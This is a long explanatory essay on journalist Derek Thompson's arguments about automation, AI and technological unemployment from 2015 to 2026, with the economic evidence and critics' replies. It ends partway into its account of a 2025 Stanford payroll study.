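# Derek Thompson on AI and technological unemployment, 2015 to 2026

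## 2015: the case for "A World Without Work"

Derek Thompson is an American journalist who wrote for The Atlantic for many years and now publishes a Substack newsletter and hosts the podcast Plain English. Since the 2010s he has returned repeatedly to the question of whether computers will leave people with less paid work. He first wrote about it at length in "A World Without Work", the cover story of The Atlantic's July/August 2015 issue. The magazine reprinted the story in 2023.

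### The economics behind the question

Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of jobs caused by machines taking over the work. It differs from unemployment in a recession, which fades once people and firms start spending again. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who made the term famous in 1930, attributed it to ways of saving labor "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour" (quoted in Frey and Osborne, *The Future of Employment*, 2013). On his account, machines cause technological unemployment only when they replace workers faster than the economy can find them other work.

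People feared technological unemployment long before the term existed. Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent on the knitting frame he invented in 1589 because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites rioted against new machinery, and the government sent 12,000 men against them. Many artisans lost their trades, but work in general did not run out. Economists later used the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labor-saving machines must reduce the total number of jobs.

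Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, learned the standard rebuttal as a student at MIT in the early 1970s. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Summers (2014) recalled the argument that machines raise output, the extra output becomes someone's income, and spending that income creates demand for other work. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the labor economist David Autor (2016) concluded that new technology changes the kinds of jobs and their pay more than their number, with workers in the middle losing ground to those at the top and bottom. These arguments explain why machines needn't reduce the total number of jobs but don't prove that they can't, so Thompson could still argue that they might.

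Thompson relied on two statistics. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can fall while everyone keeps a job, if profits grow faster than pay. The prime-age employment rate is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. That age range excludes most students and retirees, and the rate includes people who have given up looking for work among those without jobs, while the ordinary unemployment rate excludes them.

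### Three reasons for concern

Thompson granted that people had been wrongly predicting the end of work for about 300 years. He then gave three reasons why this time might be different.

Thompson began with labor's falling share of income. In the United States it dropped in the 1980s, recovered somewhat in the 1990s, and dropped again after 2000, to the lowest level since the government began keeping track. He compared AT&T, which was the country's most valuable company in 1964 and employed 758,611 people, with Google, which was worth more in 2015, even after adjusting for inflation, and employed about 55,000. Citing the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, he wrote that almost half of the decline in labor's share came from businesses replacing workers with computers and software.

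In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) measured how the falling price of investment goods, which economists often attribute to information technology, affected labor's share of income worldwide. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which they estimated at 1.25. At that value, when capital gets 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.25 percent more of it per worker, so spending on capital rises relative to spending on wages and labor's share falls. Had the elasticity been below one, as most earlier estimates implied, cheaper machines would have raised labor's share.

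So "roughly half" depends on one contested number. Karabarbounis and Neiman were cautious about the rest of the decline. In *Trends in Factor Shares* (2018), they gave an important role to higher markups, the gap between firms' prices and their costs, and wrote that economists had not agreed on the exact causes.

Thompson's next reason was the growing number of people without work, or without the work they had trained for. About one in six American men aged 25 to 54 had no job in 2015. Two years earlier, Summers had found that one in 20 men of that age was not working in the 1950s and 1960s. He extended the trend and projected that between one in seven and one in six would not be working in about a decade. But Summers removed the effects of the business cycle before extending the trend. Thompson's figure was an unadjusted count from six years after the end of a severe recession, and some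 of those men were presumably still out of work because of it.

He also cited recent college graduates, more of whom than in 2000 were underemployed, meaning that they held jobs that had not traditionally required a degree. It isn't obvious that technology was the cause. Autor drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact at a February 2015 panel on automation with Summers. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published long extracts in *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015). Autor listed the movement of skilled workers into less skilled occupations among his reasons to doubt that technology was changing the labor market quickly. The usual theory is that computers make educated workers more valuable, which doesn't easily explain why more graduates would end up in jobs that don't require a degree.

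Thompson's last reason was that software was becoming able to do more. He relied on the 2013 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, which became famous for its estimate that 47 percent of American employment was "at risk" of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two.

Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne took 70 occupations they felt confident about and marked each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations by nine traits that make work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They used a statistical model of how the traits related to the marks to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

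When they trained the model on half the marked occupations, it reproduced the marks on the other half well. This shows that the judgments were consistent with one another, but not that they were right about what computers could do. They also considered only what machines could technically do, and wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". The model left out new jobs, as well as wages, regulation and public resistance, which all affect whether a firm buys a machine.

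Thompson had first written about the forecast in January 2014, in an article carried by Nextgov. *What Jobs Will the Robots Take?* described two moats that had so far protected workers. Social intelligence protected managers and professionals, while what Thompson called the Moravec moat protected low-paid manual workers. He named it after the futurist Hans Moravec, who observed that machines good at chess and arithmetic could not climb stairs. Thompson thought computers might be starting to cross both moats. As evidence he cited the self-driving car, which engineers had called impossible ten years earlier and which people found boring by 2014.

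But he had only limited trust in the list of doomed and safe occupations. He pointed out that someone forecasting the future of phones in 2004 would have extrapolated from the Nokia 2600 and missed the iPhone. He concluded that "we don't really have a clue" which jobs would go next.

By 2015 Thompson was using Frey and Osborne's forecast more boldly. He noted that the four most common American occupations (retail salesperson, cashier, food and drink server, and office clerk) employed about 15.4 million people and that all four scored as highly automatable. He also suggested that the forecast was too cautious in places. Frey and Osborne had given psychologists less than a 0.5 percent chance of being automated, but Thompson cited research in which people confided more honestly when they believed they were talking to a computer. That research is a reason to think software could do part of a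 therapist's work, but it falls well short of showing that software could do every task in the job, which was Frey and Osborne's test.

He also used a comparison with horses that the economist Wassily Leontief had made in 1983. In the passage that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reprinted, the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the railroad and the telegraph arrived. The trend reversed after the internal combustion engine arrived, so the earlier growth had been no guide to the effect of the next technology. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the same comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, in the July/August issue of Foreign Affairs. Thompson drew on their book The Second Machine Age for the point that nobody can foresee what computers will be doing in ten years.

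Leontief also joked that if horses could have voted, they might have got the necessary money out of Congress. *Jobs threatened by machines*, a 2016 newspaper column, repeats the joke and reports that most economists still rejected the analogy between horses and workers, though the consensus was weakening. The natural objection is that horses had, as Albrecht puts it in *You are not a horse*, basically one job, while people have a great many. Thompson anticipated this objection. He granted that people can do far more than pull and carry, but replied that most office jobs use only a small part of what they can do. That reply is fair for particular occupations but weaker for the economy as a whole, because a person who loses one narrow job can move to another, which a plow horse couldn't do.

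### What he predicted, and what he ruled out

Thompson predicted less than his title suggested. He expected a "slow but continual downward pressure" on wages and on the share of prime-age people with full-time jobs, and wrote that the United States was not remotely likely to see 30 or 50 percent unemployment within a decade. In time, he thought, a good part of society could stop expecting work to be central to adult life, though he based this on signs he called "murky and suggestive".

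A small model in Summers's lecture shows why machines might produce slow pressure of this kind before any wave of layoffs. Economists usually write output as Y = F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labor. More capital then makes each worker more productive and raises wages. Summers supposed that some capital could do the workers' own job instead:

Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K)

Here β is the fraction of capital in ordinary use, and each unit of the remainder does the work of λ units of labor. As owners shift capital from ordinary use to replacing labor, output rises. But the economy now has more effective labor and less ordinary capital, so wages fall and the owners' share grows. In the model, people can leave work without being fired, because the pay is no longer worth it. Summers thought some might be unable to earn a subsistence income.

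Thompson named the next recessions as the test of his argument. Firms may own a machine for years before they use it to replace workers, and they tend to make those cuts when business is bad. He quoted the economist Henry Siu, who observed that personal computers existed in the 1980s but hurt office jobs most in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The effect of driverless cars and warehouse robots might likewise stay hidden until the next downturn, or the one after that. This is a reasonable account of how firms behave, but it is a loose test because it has no end date and Thompson didn't say how large a loss of jobs would count. The next recession didn't come until 2020, and it was caused by a pandemic.

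The timing is also a problem, as Summers himself had pointed out at the February 2015 panel. If machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing fast, but the productivity figures had been dismal for a dozen years. Summers said one can't explain this by a long lag in the technology's effects and also believe that it has already caused a great deal of disruption.

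Thompson read the labor share and the missing men as early damage from technology, but he also used the lag to explain why the main effect had yet to show. These claims are compatible if the early damage was small, but then most of the decline he described had some other cause. Summers did not dismiss the worry altogether. *The Future of Work* (Summers, 2015), his own partial transcript of the panel, opens with a "confession of ignorance". Within two weeks he told an interviewer that robots were hurting the middle class, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Robots are hurting middle class workers, and education won't solve the problem* (2015).

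### Life with less work

Much of the essay is about what people would do without work. Thompson opened it in Youngstown, Ohio, where the steel mills began to close in 1977 and the loss of jobs brought depression and family breakdown as well as poverty, though robots were not the main cause of the job losses. "Industriousness has served as America's unofficial religion since its founding," he wrote, which, if true, means that people who lose work lose more than their wages. WBUR's *Could Workers Become Obsolete?* (2015) highlighted that line for a radio interview.

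Thompson sketched three futures, which he expected to overlap. In the future of consumption, people live in leisure. He was doubtful about this one because surveys show that jobless people spend much of their time watching television and sleeping. In the future of communal creativity, people make things together in shared workshops, more for satisfaction than for money. The future of contingency is the bleak one, in which people piece together a living from odd jobs and short contracts, with no security from month to month.

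He thought any mixture of these would need a much more active government. He liked New Deal-style public employment and German-style work-sharing, in which a firm that would otherwise dismiss ten of its 50 workers cuts everyone's hours by a fifth. He also considered taxing capital to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult. He wrote that it might replace lost wages but would do little to replace the company, routine, and feeling of being useful that a job provides.

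### The Roosevelt Institute's reply

Mike Konczal responded to the essay on June 29, 2015, in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy* (2015). The online version has no byline, but Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) credited it to him the next day. He thought Thompson's essay was probably the best of the many end-of-work stories that had followed the recession, and hoped it would be the last for a while.

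Konczal first argued that the scenario was improbable. A magazine writer in the 1850s could have correctly predicted that farming would shrink from 70 percent of the workforce to 20 percent over a century, and still have been wrong to conclude that work would end. This is a stronger objection to Thompson's title than to his forecast, as Konczal knew, since he quoted the "murky and suggestive" line himself. Part of the disagreement was about time horizons. In April, the Roosevelt Institute's *Technology and the Future of Work* (2015) had found the same confusion across the whole debate. Still, the farming example counts against even the modest forecast, because there too a technology removed most of the existing jobs without causing a slow, general decline in work.

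His main complaint was about the political effect of such stories, which imply that nobody needs to organize a union or fight for full employment because work is about to vanish. To show how far off the end of work is, he supposed that hours of work peaked in 2015 and then fell by 4 percent a year for 34 years, to about a quarter of the starting level. Americans would still put in some two billion years of work over that period, and the conditions of that work would matter a great deal. He added that firms have little reason to build robots while labor is cheap, so strong unions and high wages might be the quickest route to automation. Frey and Osborne had similarly listed cheap labor among the things that could slow the automation they forecast.

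Thompson's qualifications partly answer this criticism. A slow squeeze on wages and full-time jobs makes bargaining power more urgent, and nothing in his forecast suggests that workers should wait for automation. But Konczal was talking about the genre's effect on readers, and a qualification deep inside a very long article does little to offset the announcement of a world without work on the cover.

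Konczal also said that these stories skip the transition. Work can shrink because some people leave the labor force or because everyone works shorter hours, and these are very different societies. Thompson deserves more credit on this point than Konczal gave him. He forecast the first kind of decline and proposed work-sharing to turn it into the second. His future of contingency is also hardly one of the "quasi-utopias" Konczal described, though it is less bleak than Konczal's own picture of people living as refugees and trying not to starve.

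Thompson's hedges don't answer two of the objections. Konczal argued that the weak wages and missing workers of recent decades are a separate issue from the long-run course of technology, and that evidence of the first doesn't establish the second. In his view, institutions and trade had as much to do with the weak wages and missing workers as technology did. Two of Thompson's three reasons relied on this kind of evidence. Calling the signs murky lowers confidence in them but doesn't make them signs of automation.

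The other objection is about ownership. Thompson wanted to tax capital and share out the proceeds, though he admitted this would be politically hard because the rich would resent paying for other people's idleness. Konczal expected a bigger obstacle. If machines did most of the work, their owners' assets would soar in value, and this small group might be rich enough to block the tax. Owners would gain that power even if income shifted toward them slowly.

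## 2016 to 2022: low unemployment and the turn to workism

Thompson had expected slow downward pressure on the share of prime-age Americans with full-time jobs. The share with any job rose every year in the four years after his essay, fell sharply in 2020, and had almost recovered by 2022. The unemployment rates below are annual averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The employment rates come from *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

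| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| Prime-age employment rate | 77.2% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 79.9% |

The prime-age rate, the better guide of the two, was 81.5 percent in 2000, and by 2019 it had recovered nearly two-thirds of its decline between 2000 and 2015. It includes part-time jobs, which Thompson did not count in his forecast, but it's hard to see a general decline in work in these numbers.

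Of his three reasons for concern, the one about missing workers weakened most. He was still discussing the missing men on the radio in July 2016, when WBUR (2016) reported that the share of prime-age men neither working nor looking for work had doubled since the 1970s. The recovery suggests that many people without jobs in 2015 were still suffering from the recession, but it didn't end the longer decline in work among men. Binder and Bound (2019), in *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men*, described half a century of steady decline in the share of prime-age men working or looking for work. Donnelly, in *Who needs work?*, repeated a figure from a September 2016 Atlantic article that 22 percent of men aged 21 to 30 without a college degree had not worked at all in the previous year. Donnelly also reported a new projection by Summers that more than a third of men aged 25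 to 54 would be out of work by mid-century. Summers offered falling marriage rates as a possible cause alongside technology.

Labor's share of income stopped falling before the pandemic but did not recover. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index, which sets the 2017 level at 100, stood at 99.7 and 99.5 in the first two quarters of 2015 and moved between 98.9 and 101.3 in 2019. It later fell to 96.2 at the end of 2023 and 93.7 by the third quarter of 2026. The reason based on labor's share therefore held up better than the one about missing workers, although the index can't show whether technology caused the fall.

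Employment figures can't directly test his remaining reason, the growing ability of software. But the four occupations he had identified in 2015 as both very common and highly automatable had not gone away. In a 2019 interview, WBUR's *You Might Love Your Job. But Does Your Job Love You Back?*, Thompson listed cashiers, salespeople and food servers among the most common American jobs. After four more years, hiring showed little sign of the automation Frey and Osborne had thought possible, though this doesn't refute them, because they did not forecast what firms would buy.

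### Was 2020 a fair test?

Thompson had said the next recessions would test his argument, and the one in 2020 was severe. That year, 26.4 million people were unemployed at some point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Experience of the Population* (2022). In 2022 the number was 13.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Experience of the Population* (2023).

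The recovery was also far quicker than the previous one. Prime-age employment averaged 79.9 percent in 2007 and didn't return to that level until 2019. After 2020 it took two years to come within a tenth of a point of its 2019 level, and in 2023 it exceeded that level, at 80.7 percent according to FRED. If firms had used the slump to permanently cut a large part of the workforce, employment should not have recovered this way.

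Still, the pandemic recession was a poor test of the mechanism Thompson had described. The pandemic and the efforts to contain it shut down much ordinary business, and a restaurant that closes because of a virus needs its cooks again when it reopens. Government relief then shortened the slump. In *Revenge of the robots*, Avent credited the relief with giving people who weren't rich more money to spend, which made demand surge. Managers were under pressure to reorganize their firms around machines for less time than they had been after 2008. An ordinary recession with a slow recovery would have been a better test, but none occurred in these years.

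Ryan Avent, a journalist at The Economist who wrote a 2016 book on technology and labor, also thought the shortage of workers after the pandemic might set off automation. Like Konczal, he thought cheap labor had held automation back, but now Amazon was offering $18 an hour to start in its warehouses and other employers had to compete. Thompson's timing is nearly the opposite, with firms automating when business is bad. Both accounts could be true, but anyone who accepts both can explain a delay at any point in the business cycle, and then needs some other way to tell whether automation is happening.

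### Productivity and the dispute over Andrew Yang

Productivity offers such a check. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and for small changes it follows a simple rule:

productivity growth ≈ growth in output − growth in hours worked

Over the four quarters to the end of 2015, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded growth of 2.1 percent in output and 1.3 percent in hours, so productivity grew 0.8 percent. City Journal's *Is Technology Destroying the Labor Market* gives the example of automation cutting the number of workers an activity needs from ten to five, which doubles output per worker. The economy then makes the same amount with fewer hours if the other five stay jobless, or makes more if they find other work. Productivity should rise in both cases, unless their new jobs are much less productive than the old ones.

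Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in the 2020 presidential race, said that automation was already destroying jobs on a huge scale and called for a universal basic income. Horowitz replied in *Why Andrew Yang is totally wrong about robots replacing workers*, published in September 2019, that unemployment was at a 50-year low, and lower still among manufacturing workers, who were supposed to be the most exposed. Productivity had grown by less than 2 percent a year since the financial crisis, compared with 3 to 4 percent in the early 2000s, and Horowitz thought the country had too few robots.

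The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, also disputed Yang's account of the past. Yang had cited a study attributing 88 percent of the job losses between 2000 and 2010 to automation. CEPR's *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019) pointed out that the trade deficit had grown from 3 percent of GDP to almost 6 percent in that period. Manufacturing had lost very few jobs between 1970 and 2000 and had gained a few since 2010. Automation could explain this pattern only if it had eliminated few jobs for 30 years, eliminated many over the next ten, and then stopped eliminating them.

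Project Syndicate's *Two Myths About Automation* reported that total factor productivity had been stagnating since 2005 in the United States and other rich countries. This measures the output that extra labor and capital don't account for. The article used it because labor productivity can be low simply because firms aren't investing in equipment.

Avent accepted the figures but thought people used them too confidently. In *Ok Computer*, Avent imagined that a driverless truck able to handle any route went on sale tomorrow. Most firms would keep their existing trucks, because new ones are expensive and the early versions might have faults. But drivers would immediately lose bargaining power, since their employers could threaten to replace them. Their pay and conditions might worsen for years while they all still had jobs. Low pay would then give firms less reason to buy the new trucks, and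 workers displaced elsewhere would take low-productivity jobs that held down the country's average productivity.

This shows that technology can harm workers even when productivity is growing slowly. The argument is close to Summers's model, in which machines lower wages before they cause mass job losses. But it only concerns what could happen, and gives no evidence that machines had caused the weak labor market of the 2010s. The productivity figures are strong evidence against Yang's claim that mass displacement was already under way. They are weaker evidence against Thompson's gradual forecast than against his reading of the missing men as early damage from technology.

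The figures for 2022 show even less sign of automation. Productivity fell 1.7 percent on average that year, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics called the largest annual decline since 1974. In the year to the first quarter of 2023, the bureau found that hours worked rose 2.2 percent while output rose only 1.4 percent. The aftermath of the pandemic probably distorted these numbers, so the years before 2020 are better evidence.

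### Yglesias: too little spending

Matthew Yglesias, then at Vox, answered the Atlantic's cover story within weeks. In *The automation myth*, Yglesias (2015) argued that faster automation had caused none of the economy's recent problems, because automation had slowed down. Productivity had grown fastest between 1948 and 1973, when refrigerators put milkmen out of work and automatic switches replaced telephone operators. Over that period, total employment grew by more than half and wages rose well ahead of inflation, while average hours fell from about 1,909 a year in 1950 to 1,797 in 1973.

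His alternative was weak demand, meaning that households, firms and governments were spending too little. When sales are poor, managers hire fewer people and have little money for new equipment. Weak demand therefore explains both slow hiring and slow productivity growth, whereas rapid automation would have slowed hiring but sped up productivity growth. The 2015 article is mostly about productivity and covers demand only briefly. Yglesias (2025), in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, put demand first. He blamed the slow recovery after 2009 on policymakers who feared inflation, and contrasted it with the rapid recovery after 2020, when policymakers made different choices.

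"I believe time proved me correct on this," he wrote. The record supports him on the main point, since people went back to work once there was enough spending. Even Avent, who had taken the automation worry seriously for years, agreed that weak demand had been by far the biggest problem for workers in the 2010s. Technology may still have affected wages and which jobs people did, and the recovery provides little evidence about the effect of a different technology later.

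Yglesias drew that last distinction himself. In March 2025 he went through his record to say it was now time to think seriously about AI taking jobs. By February 2026, in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, he was planning an article that assumed AI would sharply reduce demand for major kinds of white-collar work, which he called a much more restrained claim than saying it would replace all jobs. He thought lawyers and accountants might become teachers, but he gave up on the article because he expected AI to keep changing during that shift.

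The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, wrote that Yglesias found it plausible both that AI would level off as one more important invention and that it would grow into a superintelligence, and didn't know which to expect. DeLong saw no evidence of a rapid overturning of society and thought it unhelpful to stop planning for the next decade because of the possibility. Yglesias had not withdrawn his explanation of the 2010s, but he no longer treated it as a guide to what came next.

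### Workism

By early 2019, with unemployment below 4 percent, Thompson was writing about people who worked too much. *Workism Is Making Americans Miserable* (Thompson, 2019) opens with a prediction from the same 1930 essay in which Keynes discussed technological unemployment. Keynes predicted that people in the 21st century would work 15 hours a week and struggle to fill their leisure. He was partly right, as the average American work year had shrunk by more than 200 hours, but rich, college-educated men were working more than they had decades earlier.

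Thompson's explanation was that economists had failed to foresee work becoming a source of identity. A job was still a necessity for the poor and the middle class, he wrote, but for the college-educated elite it had become something like a religion, promising community and transcendence. He called this workism, and his definition also included the belief that any policy to improve people's lives must encourage more work.

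He supported this with figures on working hours. Between 1950 and 2012, annual hours per employee fell by about 40 percent in Germany and the Netherlands but only 10 percent in the United States. In 1980 the highest-earning American men worked shorter weeks than men on middle and low incomes, but by 2005 the richest tenth of married men worked the longest. He also cited a Pew survey in which 95 percent of teenagers said that having a job they enjoyed would be extremely or very important to them as adults, while 47 percent said the same about getting married.

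Rich men work longer hours, but that doesn't show that they do it out of something like faith. Thompson wrote that the pattern "defies economic logic", which is too strong, because highly paid people give up more income than others when they take an hour off. He acknowledged that long hours might be an arms race for status and income. The religious interpretation depends more on what people say about their work, including Thompson, who confessed that he was a workist and that writer's block could put him in "an existential funk".

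Thompson objected that most jobs can't supply what workists ask of them. Unlike a believer's god, which can't be disproved, a career can visibly fail, and an employer can fire you. He wanted work to be less central to life and hoped basic income, parental leave and subsidized child care would make long hours less necessary.

The 2019 essay changed Thompson's question about work more than his forecast about automation. He had already described work as a religion in the 2015 article, to explain why losing it would hurt so much. In 2019 he applied the idea to people who had work and expected too much from it. He linked to the earlier article and wrote that automation and AI "may soon threaten the labor force", which he argued made it unwise to tie welfare so closely to having a job. He also wrote that machines weren't ready to run the world's factories or care for the sick. That sounds less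 urgent than the 2015 article, but it's compatible with a forecast of slow decline.

The essay complicates one part of Thompson's older argument, that a good part of society might eventually stop expecting work to be central to adult life. It describes the people best able to afford leisure choosing to work more. If workism is real, rising productivity won't by itself bring Keynes's short workweek, at least for the elite.

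In the 2019 WBUR interview, Thompson still said that a basic income "might become necessary" if automation and AI permanently eroded the workforce and left a large group of people with no meaningful connection to the economy. He is not known to have explicitly retracted his 2015 argument during these years.

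## December 2022 to August 2025: ChatGPT and the jobs of young graduates

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, at the end of November 2022. In December, Thompson argued in The Atlantic that AI now threatened the creative jobs people had thought safest. A WBUR radio segment with him, *What AI could mean for creative professions* (2022), began from the same observation that people had assumed for years that AI could threaten only routine work, but programs could now imitate creative writing and illustration.

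Frey and Osborne, whose forecast Thompson had used in 2015, had counted originality among the traits that protect an occupation from automation. When they returned to the subject ten years later, they weren't greatly alarmed, because they expected companies to use AI more for variations on existing products than for new creative works, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts*. But much paid creative work consists of such variations, so illustrators and copywriters could lose commissions even if Frey and Osborne are right.

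### *On Work* and the housewives

*On Work* (Thompson, 2023), a short paperback published that April, collects six of Thompson's Atlantic essays. One is about housewives, who worked about 51 hours a week in 1920 and 53 in the 1960s, although refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines had spread in between. In *Derek Thompson on Working* (Hickey, 2023), an interview with the journalist Walt Hickey, Thompson explained that families had used the machines to raise their standards of cleanliness. He expected something similar from ChatGPT, and said that an academic who could compile a bibliography in 15 seconds instead of two weeks might write more papers.

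The comparison explains why people stay busy better than it explains why they stay employed. A family can spend all the time it saves on more cleaning, because nobody has to buy the extra cleanliness. But if ChatGPT doubles a copywriter's hourly output, an agency has to sell twice as much copy to need the same number of copywriters.

Thompson told Hickey that AI might become better than people at "neurofactoring", or making things with the brain, which is what many office workers do. He thought some displaced workers might manage the AI and others might move into luxury services, where customers pay for inefficiency, such as a waiter who keeps topping up their water. This is a version of the old argument that spending shifts to other work, and he offered it only as a possibility. He didn't say what such jobs would pay. A former analyst waiting tables would also be underemployed, and Thompson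 had treated underemployment as a warning sign in 2015.

*On Work* includes the 2015 essay, apparently without revision. In a newsletter also called *On Work*, Yang quoted the essay's main forecast and a statistic on high-tech jobs that still ended in 2013. In another essay in the book, Thompson (2023) measured the growth of student debt over the 12 years since 2007, so that essay had not been updated since 2019. The publisher's description mentions no new commentary, and Thompson is not known to have added any on how the forecast had held up over eight years of mostly rising employment.

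### The recent-grad gap

Thompson returned to the question in April 2025 with new data, in The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had reported that conditions for recent college graduates had "deteriorated noticeably", with 5.8 percent unemployed. New MBAs from elite programs were also struggling, and law school applications were surging, as they had during the financial crisis, when young people went to graduate school to avoid the job market.

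He proposed an indicator that he called the recent-grad gap:

recent-grad gap = unemployment rate of the whole labor force − unemployment rate of recent graduates

About 4.2 percent of the whole labor force was unemployed, compared with 5.8 percent of young graduates, a gap of −1.6 percentage points. For four decades the gap had almost always been positive, because young graduates are fairly cheap to hire and have just spent four years studying. Thompson reported that it was now the lowest on record.

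The gap can reach a record low without any rise in graduate unemployment. If 5 percent of graduates are out of work throughout, and the rate for the whole labor force falls from 6 to 4 percent, the gap drops from +1 to −1 percentage point. This may partly explain the record low. The Harvard economist David Deming told Thompson that workers without degrees had been doing unusually well. Deming also pointed out that the share of people in their late twenties with a bachelor's degree had risen from 30 to 40 percent since the years before the Great Recession, mostly through less selective colleges. The graduates of 2025 were therefore a less select group than those of earlier decades.

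Thompson offered three explanations and thought each "might be a little bit true". One was that the job market for young people had never fully recovered from the pandemic, or even from the Great Recession. High interest rates had then hit technology firms hard, and software programming's share of job postings on the recruitment site Indeed had fallen by more than half since 2022. Another was that a degree had become less of an advantage. Research at the San Francisco Fed suggested that the lifetime-earnings gap between college and high-school graduates had stopped widening around 2010.

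The remaining explanation was AI. Deming observed that young graduates in white-collar firms read and synthesize information and produce reports and presentations, which generative AI also does. In the strongest version of this explanation, a consulting firm had found that five 22-year-olds with ChatGPT could do the work of 20, and law firms and technology companies had found much the same. Thompson repeated his earlier point that firms use recessions to replace workers with technology. He also suggested that spending on AI infrastructure might be crowding out spending on new hires. In that case AI would reduce the hiring of graduates without doing any of their work, which isn't technological unemployment in the usual sense.

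He gave several reasons to doubt the strongest reading. Very powerful AI should cause a surge in productivity, but one was hard to find in the data. A New York Fed survey of firms the year before had found that AI had a negligible effect on hiring. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, saw no clear evidence of displacement yet and thought firms worried about short-term profits were avoiding beginners because they take time to train.

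The survey is the best of these reasons because employers answered questions about hiring. The productivity figures are less useful here than they were against Andrew Yang's claims of mass displacement in 2019. Recent graduates are a small part of the workforce, so firms could replace many of them without visibly changing national output per hour.

Thompson concluded that the market for young graduates was "flashing a yellow light". About a week later he discussed it with Deming on his podcast, in an episode titled *The Job Market for Young Grads Is Flashing Red*. The title was more alarming, but there were no new figures, and the episode's summary relied on the same New York Fed report. Deming's account was calmer than the title. He thought the business cycle was the most likely explanation. He said firms hire new graduates as an investment that will pay off in a few years, so they cut back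 when the future looks uncertain, much as they do with equipment. He rejected the idea that college no longer pays, which weakens Thompson's second explanation. The title may have referred to how bad the market was rather than to the cause, but Deming gave no new reason to think the cause was AI.

### From "definitely" to "almost certainly no"

In August 2025 Thompson reviewed the debate in a newsletter article, *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*. He counted four successive answers in five months to whether AI was reducing work for young Americans: possibly, definitely yes, almost certainly no and plausibly yes. The first answer came from his own April article.

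"Definitely yes" came from news organizations and AI executives who made stronger versions of Thompson's claim. The New York Times wrote that the AI job apocalypse might already have arrived for some graduates, and Axios wrote that AI was keeping recent graduates out of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Thompson called this forecast "audacious". Its number and deadline make it easier to check than Thompson's own 2015 forecast, but it was not evidence of what AI had done by 2025.

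The evidence for "almost certainly no" was better. Economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, examined government data in several ways and found little sign that AI had affected unemployment. They found even less sign that workers were moving from exposed occupations to less exposed ones, as one would expect if AI were driving them out. The vast majority of firms also reported that AI had no net effect on their employment. Brookings noted in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* that unemployment in these data had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

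The Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* also showed that some popular figures were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The chart, which was not Thompson's, put unemployment among recent computer engineering graduates at 7.5 percent, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere between 4 and 11 percent. Meanwhile, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported that the fall in entry-level technology hiring seemed to have reversed.

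In July, the economics writer Noah Smith reviewed this research in *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (2025). Thompson quoted Smith's conclusion that the evidence seemed to be "very strongly against" the idea that AI was killing jobs for new graduates or anyone else. An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on the economics of AI* (2025) criticizes journalists for accepting the usual interpretation of the graduate figures and names Thompson as the one exception. Smith also reported an objection by Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab that most of the change in the gap on Thompson's own graph came before generative AI.

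Gimbel's objection is serious for the recent-grad gap, since AI can't have caused a decline that preceded it, but it doesn't rule out an effect after 2022. Later research suggests that remote work may explain part of the change. FlowingData's *Rise in remote work a factor in young worker unemployment* (2026) describes research comparing jobs that people can and can't do from home. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment among young graduates rose by almost one percentage point in jobs they could do remotely, while it fell slightly among older workers in such jobs. The increase coincided with the pandemic, and the researchers argued that AI was not yet a main cause. If beginners are harder to train remotely, this fits Deming's account of graduates as an investment.

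By the middle of the summer Thompson considered the debate "well and truly settled" and thought AI was probably not wrecking employment for young people. Then Stanford University emailed him about a new paper.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a payroll company, that cover millions of workers every month and include their ages and occupations. A few months earlier, Bharat Chandar had written a paper using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and found no major disruption in jobs exposed to AI across the economy. But that survey includes too few software engineers aged 22 to 25 to draw firm conclusions about them. The new results were therefore compatible with the older ones, because a large effect on a small group may barely change an average.

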